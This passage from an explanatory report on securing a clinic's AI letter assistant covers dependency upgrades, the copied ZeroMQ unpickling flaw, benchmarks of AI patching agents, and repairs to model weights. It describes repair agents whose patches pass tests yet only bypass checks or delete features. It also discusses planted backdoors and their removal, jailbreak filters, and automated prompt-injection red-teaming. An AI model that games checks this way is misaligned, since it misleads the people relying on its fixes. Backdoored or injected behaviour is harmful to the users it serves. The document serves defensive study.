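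7. A developer reads the change and the results.
8. The developer merges the change into the main copy of the code, ready for release.

Severity scores are becoming less useful for ranking vulnerabilities. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2026 review by Lbath, Suri and colleagues at NIST and two universities, reports that 56% of the scored vulnerabilities published from July to October 2026 were rated Critical or High. The developers should first fix flaws that attackers already use, then flaws in code that outsiders can reach. An attacker has to replace the adapter file to exploit the PyTorch flaw, so a flaw in the inference server's network code may be more urgent even if its score is lower. The ranking should run daily because, among the flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median delay before listing was only two to five days.

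A dependency bot, such as GitHub's Dependabot, reads the file that lists the project's libraries and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can test and discuss. For PyTorch the whole proposal may be two lines:

```
-torch==2.5.1
+torch==2.6.0
```

Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which projects accepted 65% of automated security updates and 3% of the updates broke the build. The breakage rate is probably higher for a library like PyTorch, because so much other software depends on its exact version.

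### What can go wrong with a new PyTorch

Each PyTorch build for NVIDIA's graphics processors works with a particular version of CUDA, the software that runs programs on those processors. CUDA in turn needs a recent enough driver on the clinic's computer. Inference servers often add compiled code for speed, which works only with the PyTorch version it was compiled for. The server's developers may therefore pin PyTorch, requiring exactly version 2.5.1. The bot's pull request then fails at the build step, and the assistant's developers must wait for a new server release or replace several components at once.

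The program may build successfully but refuse to load an adapter it used to accept, because the new version turns `weights_only` on by default. A developer in a hurry could turn the option off. The tests would then pass and the scanner would stop reporting the CVE, but a malicious adapter would be as dangerous as before.

The letters may change too, because of the same kind of rounding that makes quantised files hard to reproduce. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A new PyTorch version may add the same numbers in a different order to save time. The difference is tiny, but if two possible next words have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the letter depends on that word.

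A test that compares new letters with stored ones word for word will therefore fail after harmless upgrades, and developers will soon ignore it. A better test compares what matters in a letter, such as the drug, the dose and the patient's name. Suppose the developers run 500 invented notes through both versions. If the old version gets three doses wrong and the new one gets five, the difference is probably due to chance, but if the new one gets 15 wrong, they should not release it.

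These tests need an accelerator (a graphics processor or similar chip that does the model's arithmetic quickly). Ordinary build servers don't have one, and many projects skip the tests when it's missing. The developers may then see a green tick beside "212 passed, 38 skipped", even though only the 38 skipped tests cover the code the clinic will run. They should count a skipped test as a failure, or rent a machine with an accelerator for the last test run before each merge.

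If the developers can't upgrade yet, they can backport the fix, which means adapting it to the old version. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) tested backporting tools on 45 cases in which researchers could run both an exploit and the developers' tests. The best tool, PortGPT, produced a patch that passed both in 36 cases. But a backport to PyTorch 2.5.1 would leave the developers maintaining their own build of a very large library. For this flaw, it is easier to convert the adapter to safetensors on an isolated machine and remove the call to `torch.load`, which protects the assistant until they can upgrade.

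### A copied flaw that no dependency list shows

The pipeline starts with an alert, but some flaws never trigger one. *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the security company Oligo described the same dangerous code in inference servers from several organisations.

An inference server often divides its work among several processes that send each other messages. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces a vulnerability in some of these servers to `recv_pyobj()`, a function in the Python package for the messaging library ZeroMQ. The function receives a message and unpickles it. The affected servers accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could reach the right port could run code on the machine.

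Oligo first found this in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and then in several other servers. Developers had copied whole files between projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server used code from both.

Suppose the clinic's inference server contains such a copied file. A perfect SBOM would list the server and all its direct and indirect dependencies, including ZeroMQ. It would not list vLLM, because copying a file from vLLM does not make vLLM a dependency. The scanner would therefore not match the CVE for vLLM's flaw. The ZeroMQ entry would not help either, because `recv_pyobj()` works as its developers intended and ZeroMQ needs no fix.

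The developers can search the code itself:

```
grep -rnE "recv_pyobj|pickle\.loads" ./letter-assistant --include="*.py"
```

Someone then has to check whether an outsider can reach each result. Developers who copy a file could record its origin in CycloneDX's `pedigree` field, which also names the adapter's parent model. A responder could then search inventories for code taken from vLLM.

Oligo's account also gives some idea of how quickly AI projects fix such flaws:

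| Project | What its developers did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer, safe engine the default | May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key | May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with another data format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes | Still open when Oligo published |
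| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Nothing | Still open when Oligo published |

The table shows that a public fix in one project did little to protect the others. vLLM's fix came seven months after Meta's, and SGLang was still vulnerable more than a year after Meta's. The table can't show how long each team took to respond, because Oligo doesn't give the date of each report.

It is harder to tell how quickly companies that run these servers install the fixes. For software in general, Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which patches for client programs could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. They also cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Companies may well patch AI servers more slowly, given the trouble with PyTorch upgrades, but that is a guess.

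### How repair agents work, and how well

An AI agent that writes a patch usually starts with the source code, a description of the flaw, and an exploit, which is an input that triggers the flaw. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. In a fixed workflow, a program finds the suspicious functions, has a language model rewrite them, tests the result and sends any errors back to the model for another try. A single agent chooses its own next step, such as searching the code or running a test. A multi-agent system divides the job among several agents. The fourth design is a general coding agent, for which the study used Claude Code.

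Claude Code successfully patched 16 of 19 Java flaws and the best specialised system patched 13, though Claude Code used many more tokens. A difference this small could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it stopped the exploit and passed the project's tests, which is a weak standard.

Their 19 flaws came from the AI Cyber Challenge, the largest public trial of such systems so far. DARPA, the US defence research agency, organised the two-year competition, and seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source projects, including curl, Wireshark and Log4j. Security experts wrote most of the flaws by hand, so that a model could not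 have seen the fixes in its training data.

Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, or 68% of all those planted, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted a patch after 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11, all in Java. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the reported figure of $152 per task covers both patches and easier successes, such as demonstrating a flaw without fixing it, so it is not the price of a patch alone.

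*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's own account, reports that the team's system submitted patches for 42 planted flaws after the patches had passed all its internal tests. The organisers inspected the patches by hand and gave credit for only 31.

### Why a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

The exploit test covers one attack, and there may be others. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) gives the example of plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that each file's full path begins with the folder's path. This stopped the reported attack, but if the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, a file at `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also passes, because its path begins with the same characters. The maintainers fixed this in 2025 by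 adding a slash to the end of the folder's path before comparing.

A test suite covers only the behaviour that developers thought to test, and the input that triggers a flaw is usually one they didn't think of. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, describe a crash in the PHP language when a program called `range(9.9, '0')`, which mixes a number with text. An AI tool's patch rejected the call with an error, which stopped the crash and passed the existing tests. But PHP's specification allows the call, and the developers' fix makes it return ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. The AI tool's patch failed a test that the developers had added for this behaviour.

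Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison for 209 flaws in 20 projects, using three repair tools with two models from 2025. The tools produced 2,952 patches that stopped the exploit and passed the existing tests. Of these, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the tests that developers had added with their own fixes. Some of the failing patches may be acceptable, since a developer's test can require a specific error message when another would do. But the researchers also read the 1,702 patches that passed and found that 172 merely bypassed a check.

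Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents more strictly in *PATCHBENCH*. They first found that, on an earlier benchmark, about a quarter of the patches from three leading agents were nearly the same as the developers' published fixes, which the agents may have remembered. They therefore moved old C and C++ flaws into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code. They chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions in the crash report, and wrote a reference fix for each of the 213 tasks.

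Each patch was judged partly by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically altered inputs. The patched program had to survive every variant of the attack, match the reference fix's output on harmless inputs, and pass the project's tests.

| Agent | Stopped the original exploit | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
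| Atlantis, the competition winner | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup, second place | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck, third place | 46.5% | 29.6% |
| Average of all 11 agents tested | 83.1% | 45.3% |

These results, from many more tasks, support Xu and colleagues' finding about general coding agents. Buttercup and RoboDuck used the same model as Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved far fewer tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Models released since then probably score higher, but a developer who tests their patches only against the original exploit won't be able to tell, because the best agents already stop it almost every time.

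About half of Codex's failed patches that had stopped the original exploit added a check where the program crashed without fixing the cause. Shen and colleagues illustrate this problem with an earlier flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler packed the arguments of some calls incorrectly, and the program crashed later when another component read them. An agent added a check to that component, but the compiler still packed the arguments incorrectly, so a similar call crashed somewhere else. In another case, Buttercup stopped a crash in a network tool by deleting the feature that contained it.

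Human developers make such mistakes too. *SoK* (2025), another review of automated repair, cites a study in which about 12% of security patches were defective. About 7% did not fully fix the flaw, and 5% introduced a new one. The benchmark figures for agents are much worse, but they come from deliberately difficult tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the human figures.

### Validating and reviewing a patch

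The assistant's developers have no reference fix, so they cannot repeat the PatchBench tests in full. But they can do much better than running the exploit once.

Developers can start checking a patch with a two-sided test. The exploit has to work on the old code, fail on the patched code, and work again after they remove the patch. Otherwise a broken test setup could look like a successful repair. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports that all 23 patches from its repair agent passed this test, including 11 for OpenAI's Python library, but the evidence was the agent's own record of the runs. A separate program should run the exploit and record the result. The test also needs a third outcome, "inconclusive", for a run that times out or a program that doesn't build, as Iranmanesh and colleagues point out.

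A second agent can then attack the patched program. In the P2Patch system of Iranmanesh and colleagues, one agent writes a patch and another looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw. If it finds one, the first agent must block that too. On 101 known flaws, the attacking agent found a new exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had stopped the original one. The finished patches blocked 84.7% of a separate set of attacks that the official fixes also block, compared with 78.1% for patches Claude Code wrote in a single pass. The gain is modest, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no other attack would work. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) makes the same point about replaying exploits, running tests and fuzzing.

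The developers can also run the old and new code on thousands of ordinary inputs and look for differences. Somebody then has to decide which differences are mistakes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that a tool called PatchDiff compared 877 patches for ordinary bugs with the developers' versions and found suspicious differences in 260. Researchers examined 77 of those by hand, judged 22 wrong and four right, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

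This is why a person should still read the patch before merging it. The reviewer should find where the bad value first arises and check that the patch changes the code there. A patch needs a good explanation if it deletes a feature, edits an existing test, or adds a check that rejects more inputs than fixing the flaw requires.

The agent also needs limits of its own. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 papers in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not ones with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. The developers can provide some of both by letting the agent propose changes but not merge them, keeping passwords and patient letters off its machine, and logging every command it runs.

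### Agents at work on real software

Lbath and colleagues collected more than 50,000 sources on what language models can do in security research and prioritized results on real software. They conclude that by October 2025 agents could patch real vulnerabilities without anyone helping while they worked on a given flaw, though a person may check the patch afterwards.

One of their examples is Google's CodeMender, which had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by that month. Before passing on a patch, it checks that the patch fixes the root cause and doesn't break other functions. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the selected partners using its Defense Factory service had rolled back only 0.53% of the service's fixes. That rate is impressive, but it only measures fixes that caused noticeable trouble. The 2016 fix for plexus-utils would have counted as a success by this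 measure for nine years.

The closest Anthropic equivalent in the review is a programme that reports flaws to outside maintainers. Its public dashboard counts the flaws the maintainers have fixed, rather than the patches its agents wrote. The review rates the evidence on patch validation as the weakest for any of the four abilities it covers, because most of it comes from the companies that built the systems.

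### Twice as many flaws, and no faster fixes

Lbath and colleagues found little evidence in public records that fixes are arriving sooner, as they should be if agents can write a patch in under an hour. From January to October 2026, organisations published 89,749 CVE records, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only about 2.5% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but most name no tool, so the true share is probably higher.

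The Zero Day Initiative is a programme that passes researchers' reports to software vendors. Across 1,417 of its advisories, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but this was based on only 28 cases. Google's Chrome team was somewhat faster. Its median for outside reports fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 in 2026, and reports that named an AI system took 16 to 26 days.

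Deadlines probably explain part of why the median time to patch has stayed flat. The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw, and the median is usually just below that. A company that could have a patch ready in an hour may still release it with its next scheduled update. The median also covers only the flaws that vendors fixed, so it would not change if the number of unfixed flaws grew.

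Such piles do exist, as the programmes that Lbath and colleagues compared show:

| Programme | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, built into projects' own testing (2021, within 90 days) | 23,907 | 71% |
| Google's Big Sleep, selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| syzbot, automatic reports on the Linux kernel (2019–2023, within 90 days) | 8,387 | 26% |
| Trail of Bits' Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
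| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

Maintainers' workload is the most natural explanation for the low figures. A maintainer has to reproduce each flaw, judge the proposed fix, adapt it to older versions and publish a release, often as a volunteer. In 2025, the maintainers of curl confirmed only about 5% of the reports they received. By October 2026, curl's lead maintainer was describing a high volume of good reports, which may take more work than invalid ones because maintainers can't simply close them.

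The comparison is imperfect because the programmes cover different software and maintainers have had less time to deal with the newest reports. syzbot's low share predates AI agents, so the agents did not create the problem. Lbath and colleagues also mention a more hopeful reading, that if vendors now fix many more flaws in the same number of days, they are doing more work than before. Three vendors that scanned their own code shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate.

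Workload seems the better explanation for open-source projects, which make up most of the software around the clinic's model. People who report flaws can reduce maintainers' work by including a tested patch. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, but had fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. Some of that gap may be because people write patches for the easier flaws first. Even so, if the assistant's developers find `recv_pyobj()` in their inference server, they should send its maintainers one confirmed report with a small patch and a test, rather than a scanner's full output.

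## Correcting or replacing the weights

Suppose the clinic's assistant has two faults that no code patch can repair. It sometimes writes an adult dose in a letter about a child, and researchers have reported a backdoor in its base model. The table lists the possible responses from cheapest to most expensive, with rough estimates of how long each takes for a model of this size.

| Response | Time | What it can fix | What it can break |
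|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the file for a clean one | Minutes | Tampering after release | An adapter that fits only the old version |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Hours to days | Anything a checker can recognise | Harmless requests, which it may block |
| Add a corrective prefix or adapter | Hours | Broad habits, such as toxic language | Earlier patches and some general knowledge |
| Edit selected weights | Hours, once someone has located the fault | One backdoor or one fact | Related behaviour |
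| Fine-tune again | Hours to weeks | Whole classes of behaviour | Safeguards and unrelated skills |
| Retrain from the start | Weeks to months | Faults in the original training data | Anything, because the result is a new model |

The easier responses are often worth using even when they are not enough. The developers could add a filter for wrong doses this week and train a better adapter next month.

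### Swapping the file

If someone tampered with the clinic's copy after Example Lab released it, the clinic can compare hashes to find which files differ from the signed originals, then download those files again. Downloading all 14 GB would take about 19 minutes at 100 megabits per second.

A clean copy doesn't help if the backdoor was already in the model that Example Lab published. The clinic then needs a different version, and the adapter may not suit it. An adapter adjusts a particular set of weights, so it may load onto a new base model of the same shape without an error but make the letters worse.

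### Filtering inputs and outputs

A filter checks what enters or leaves the model and doesn't change the weights. Ordinary code may be enough for the dose fault. A program could find the drug, dose and age in each letter, compare them with a table of permitted doses, and hold back any letter whose dose is above the limit. It would miss doses written in unusual wording and hold back some letters about children who need a high dose.

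Other unwanted behaviour is too varied for a rule, so companies train a classifier, a second model that sorts requests or answers into harmful and harmless. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested how quickly a classifier can learn to stop new jailbreaks. The researchers started with one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. They had a language model write 1,000 variants of each kind, then fine-tuned the classifier on these and on harmless requests.

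Across three protected models, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kinds, and by more than 15 for modified versions that the classifier had not seen. Without the variants, about 12% of all attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers used all 1,000. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the defence works might do better.

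Filters also go out of date. Piet, Chow and colleagues (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025) trained one on the first month of a 2023 collection containing 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they retrained a filter every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, the share it missed fell from 4% to 0.3%, and it wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless requests. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. If a filter mistakes a completely new kind of attack for a harmless request, the next retraining will reinforce the mistake.

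The main drawbacks of screening exchanges with classifiers are extra computation and blocked requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The new system runs a check that takes very little computation on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

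A low average can still mean a lot of blocked work for some users. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its other models, and SecurityBrief UK reports that this model's filters can block harmless security prompts that aren't clearly safe.

Peng and colleagues also warn against relying on quick filter updates where a single bad output can do serious harm. A wrong dose for a child can do such harm, so the clinic's doctor should keep checking every letter.

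### Small patches shipped like software updates

A filter that stops a bad letter can't make the model write a good one. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) change the model's behaviour with a small file that a vendor could send to customers between major releases.

The patch is a prefix of 50 artificial tokens that the program places before every input, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The model converts each ordinary token to a list of numbers, but the artificial tokens are already lists of numbers, which training adjusts directly, so they needn't correspond to any words.

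Training has two stages. The first trains the prefix to make the model imitate answers from a safer model. The second uses pairs of answers, one good and one bad, to train the prefix to make the good one more likely. For Llama-2-7B, the same size as the clinic's model, training the patch took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours on one graphics processor. The patch file was 4.71 MB, compared with 13 GB for the whole model.

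The researchers tried such patches on three models, using prompts known to provoke toxic text. The table shows the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic reply and the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Toxic replies before | Toxic replies after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 23.3% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
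| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 1.7% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

The patch reduced toxicity most in Aya-23, but that model's general knowledge score also fell by more than five points. A vendor that measured only toxicity would have missed this loss and considered the patch its most successful.

In another test, three models gave unsafe answers to 68–70% of 320 harmful requests before patching and to none afterwards. Each patched model's fluency score matched the safer model's to four decimal places, so the two were probably giving the same stock refusals. Arif and colleagues did not test whether these patched models also refused harmless requests.

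Unlike software patches, these patches can weaken when a vendor adds another. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, the model still gave toxic replies to 43% of prompts after a patch against toxic language. The figure rose to 58% after the researchers trained the same prefix to reduce gender bias as well, and to 85% after a third round of training on refusing harmful requests. When they instead averaged three separately trained patches, the toxic rate was 99%, and the model handled only 8% of harmful requests safely, compared with 10% for the unpatched model. The paper's conclusion that vendors can combine patches by simply joining them is therefore too optimistic.

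The low compute requirement also depends on having a safer model to imitate. Training the safer model for Llama-2-7B took about 96 processor-hours, although a safe model from another family also worked. The clinic has no model that is reliably better at children's doses, so its developers would need a pharmacist to write or check the examples.

A corrective adapter works in much the same way but adds weights inside the model. In the researchers' comparison, it reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix, but slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5%. Both kinds of patch need an inventory entry, as the clinic's own adapter does, because the assistant is a different product without its patch.

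### Editing selected weights

A backdoor may be narrow enough to remove directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) does this without training, provided the defender already knows the trigger.

As a model processes text, each layer adds to a long list of numbers. The researchers run prompts with and without the trigger, average the lists for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, *b*, is the direction in which the trigger pushes the model. They could simply stop each layer from writing anything in that direction, but *b* overlaps with the directions that make the model refuse harmful requests. They therefore calculate *u*, which is *b* without the part that lies along the refusal directions, and change each layer's output weights *W* to

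*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖²

Because *b*ᵀ*u* equals ‖*u*‖², multiplying both sides by *b*ᵀ gives *b*ᵀ*W*′ = *b*ᵀ*W* − *b*ᵀ*W* = 0, so the output of the edited weights has no component along *b*. Because *u* is at right angles to the refusal directions, the edit doesn't change the output along those directions. The method, called NEEDLE, edits one layer after another and makes a small correction for the effects of earlier edits.

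Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two models with about 4 billion weights. The table gives the average share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor still worked and the relative change in ability scores.

| Method | Gemma: backdoor works | Gemma: abilities | Qwen: backdoor works | Qwen: abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.5% | | 99.1% | |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | −0.5% | 5.0% | −0.7% |
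| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% | +0.8% | 65.4% | +2.0% |
| The same, with the trigger in each prompt | 29.4% | +0.7% | 29.6% | +1.9% |
| CROW, which keeps neighbouring layers consistent | 5.0% | −14.8% | 63.3% | −4.5% |
| BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious components | 37.6% | +1.6% | 27.8% | +3.9% |

The comparison favours NEEDLE, because it used the trigger and only one of the four other methods did. NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that make a model refuse ordinary requests. Up to 15.5% of these still worked, because NEEDLE deliberately protects refusals. But in one test, harmful replies rose by 14 percentage points without this protection, compared with about 6 with it.

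Other removal methods have worked less well on a different kind of backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two of them on a backdoor in the layer that turns tokens into numbers, and neither removed it reliably. One appeared to remove it from a Qwen model, but possibly only because it made the whole model worse.

Model editing can also change single facts. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) applies it to software package names that code-writing models invent. But *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that leading methods had limited effect under realistic conditions, and *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) cites research in which changing 1% of a model's weights sharply reduced its performance on other tasks. According to *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*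 (2025), each edit also adds noise, and repeated edits push the weights further from their original meaning.

Editing is a poor choice for the clinic's dose fault because the model needs a general skill, handling age correctly for hundreds of drugs, rather than a correction to one wrong fact.

### Fine-tuning again, or starting over

A new adapter is probably the developers' best repair for the doses. They can remove letters with known errors, add correct letters about children, and retrain from the unchanged base model. This takes longer than adding a filter, but it can teach the assistant to write the right dose.

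Large companies use the same approach against attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find prompt injections. It attacks other models, observes the results and tries again, while those models are trained to resist it. It succeeded in 84% of one set of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often as the best model of four months earlier. OpenAI reports no decline in general abilities and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, so it may fail more often against other attackers.

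Fine-tuning can sometimes remove backdoors that nobody has found. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), training a model to ignore one known trigger also weakened other triggers. The paper suggests that a defender could plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, hoping to remove an attacker's too. This could help the clinic if it doesn't know the trigger, but it's hard to confirm that an unknown backdoor is gone.

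Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on legal, cybersecurity or other specialist texts became easier to attack, while their scores on general tests stayed about the same. The clinic's developers would not notice this from general tests alone.

Example Lab is responsible for retraining the base model. Retraining is the most thorough remedy if the fault came from the original data and Example Lab can identify that data, but the new model will have different weights and probably some new faults. Every adapter, prefix and edit made for the old model will need replacing.

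### Testing the fix

The tests need to cover the reported case, variants of it, and abilities that should not have changed. Peng and colleagues' experiment is a good template because it kept training and test attacks separate, included modified attacks, and measured refusals of harmless requests.

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a useful control, which is to test other contexts where the same words are correct. It also applies 100 edits in a row and repeats the tests along the way, to see whether side effects build up. For the clinic, the tests could look like this:

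| Test | Example | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported case | The original notes about the child | A fix that doesn't work |
| Variants | Other drugs, ages, units and wordings | A fix that covers only one child's notes |
| Same words, correct use | An adult who needs the dose that was wrong for the child | A fix that suppresses the dose everywhere |
| Unrelated abilities | Names, dates, diagnoses and general writing | Damage elsewhere |
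| Safeguards | Harmful and harmless requests | A model that now refuses too little or too much |

The developers should test the assistant exactly as the clinic will run it, with the same quantisation, adapter, prefix and filter. They should withhold some test variants from whoever prepares the fix, since training on the test cases would make the results meaningless.

An assistant can pass every trial and still fail in use. If it fails on a share *p* of notes, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%. At a 1% rate, a clinic that writes 2,000 letters a year about children could get about 20 wrong doses.

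For *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. For the 320 harmful requests in Arif and colleagues' test, the limit is about 0.9%. To lower it to 0.1%, the developers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The developers should also run the old version on the same notes. If it failed on 0.5% of them, it would have a 22% chance of passing 300 trials without any fix. If it failed on 2%, that chance would be about 0.2%, so the new version passing all 300 would be good evidence of improvement.

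These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one child's notes are much weaker evidence than notes about 300 different children. The limit also doesn't apply to an attacker, who can search for the rare input that works.

### What runs automatically, and what people decide

Programs can already do much of the work of finding attacks, writing variants, retraining and running tests. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes most of this process for an AI agent that uses a web browser. An automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections, and OpenAI trained the agent against them and deployed the new weights to all users. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the release or how long the cycle took. It also says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, so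 OpenAI will have to keep repeating the cycle.

People still find some of the flaws. Anthropic's report on stricter deployment rules lists rapid response and rewards for outsiders who report flaws among its safeguards. In an account of its work with US and UK government testers, Anthropic says they found blind spots in its filters, which it then improved. The testers had also built a program that turned a weak attack into a strong one, so outside testing is partly automated too.

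People also decide what counts as a fault and how much harm a fix may do. At the clinic, a pharmacist has to say which doses are right before any program can score the letters. The clinic then has to judge whether to accept an adapter that removes nine dose errors in 300 letters but causes the follow-up date to be left out of four.

### Why derived models keep the flaw

If Example Lab corrects its base model, the correction does not change the copies that other people have already fine-tuned. Suppose someone's fine-tuning changed the old weights *W* to *W* + *d*, and Example Lab later corrects the base model to *W* + *c*. The fine-tuned model's owner could try *W* + *d* + *c*, but nobody has tested that combination, and *d* may undo part of *c*.

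Other derived models need different work. The owner of a quantised copy can quantise the corrected model, and the clinic can attach its adapter to the new base, but both have to test the result. The developer of a distilled model has to retrain it or repair it separately.

Further fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove an inherited flaw. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the backdoors still worked on an average of about two thirds of triggered prompts after fine-tuning on clean examples. The results varied widely between attacks, so the clinic can't assume that training on its letters removed the base model's backdoor, even if that training changed all the weights.

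Fine-tuned models can also inherit weaknesses that nobody planted. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) studied models that handle both images and text. Simple attacks developed on a public base model often failed on fully fine-tuned versions, but better attacks developed on the same base model succeeded. The failure of the simple attacks could therefore give owners false confidence. *One Leak Away* (2025) compared five models, each fine-tuned from the same Llama 2 model. Attacks developed on one of them worked on the others at moderate but consistent rates.

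The owner of a derived model can use knowledge of its base model to defend it. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tested defenses for a private, fine-tuned speech recognition model against an attacker who had only the public base. Training the private model on attacks against the base protected it much better than training it on attacks against itself. So when someone reports a flaw in a base model, owners of models derived from it should test for that flaw, even if their own models have never shown it.

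### No standard record of what an update fixed

Those owners need to know what a correction changed before they decide whether to install the corrected model, and a new hash doesn't show this. CycloneDX's `pedigree` field can list patches and the issues they resolve, but its patch types describe changes to source code. Most behavioural flaws also have no CVE or other shared identifier to list there. SecurityBrief UK reports that, according to Anthropic, there is no common standard for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

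For now, the clinic's developers could publish a short record with the new adapter and put its hash in the AIBOM. The values here are invented:

```
behaviour:         adult dose in a letter about a child
old adapter:       e83b…914a
new adapter:       51d0…7c2e
base model:        example-lab/base-7b@3f9c…6e8f01
method:            new adapter, trained on corrected letters
test set hash:     9f27…b310
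child notes:       9 of 300 failed before, 0 of 300 after
adult notes:       2 of 300 failed before, 2 of 300 after
known side effect: leaves out the follow-up date in 4 of 300 letters
not tested:        quantised copies
```

Staff at a second clinic could read this and decide whether to update, but the clinic's scanner could not. Another developer might call the same fault "paediatric overdosing", use different notes and count failures differently. A program can check whether two updates fixed the same fault, or whether a later update brought it back, only if developers share a name for the fault and a test for it.

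## Withdrawing a bad dataset

If a fault comes from the training data, correcting the weights is only part of the repair, because the next model trained on that data may have the same fault. The people responsible have to find every model that used the data, judge whether the fault affects it, and replace the data. Then they have to retrain each affected model, try to make it unlearn the material, or accept the risk and record their reasons. Withdrawing a dataset is harder than withdrawing a faulty test. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) points out that developers can run a replacement test on existing models straight away, whereas a model keeps what it learned from a withdrawn training set.

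### The LAION-5B case

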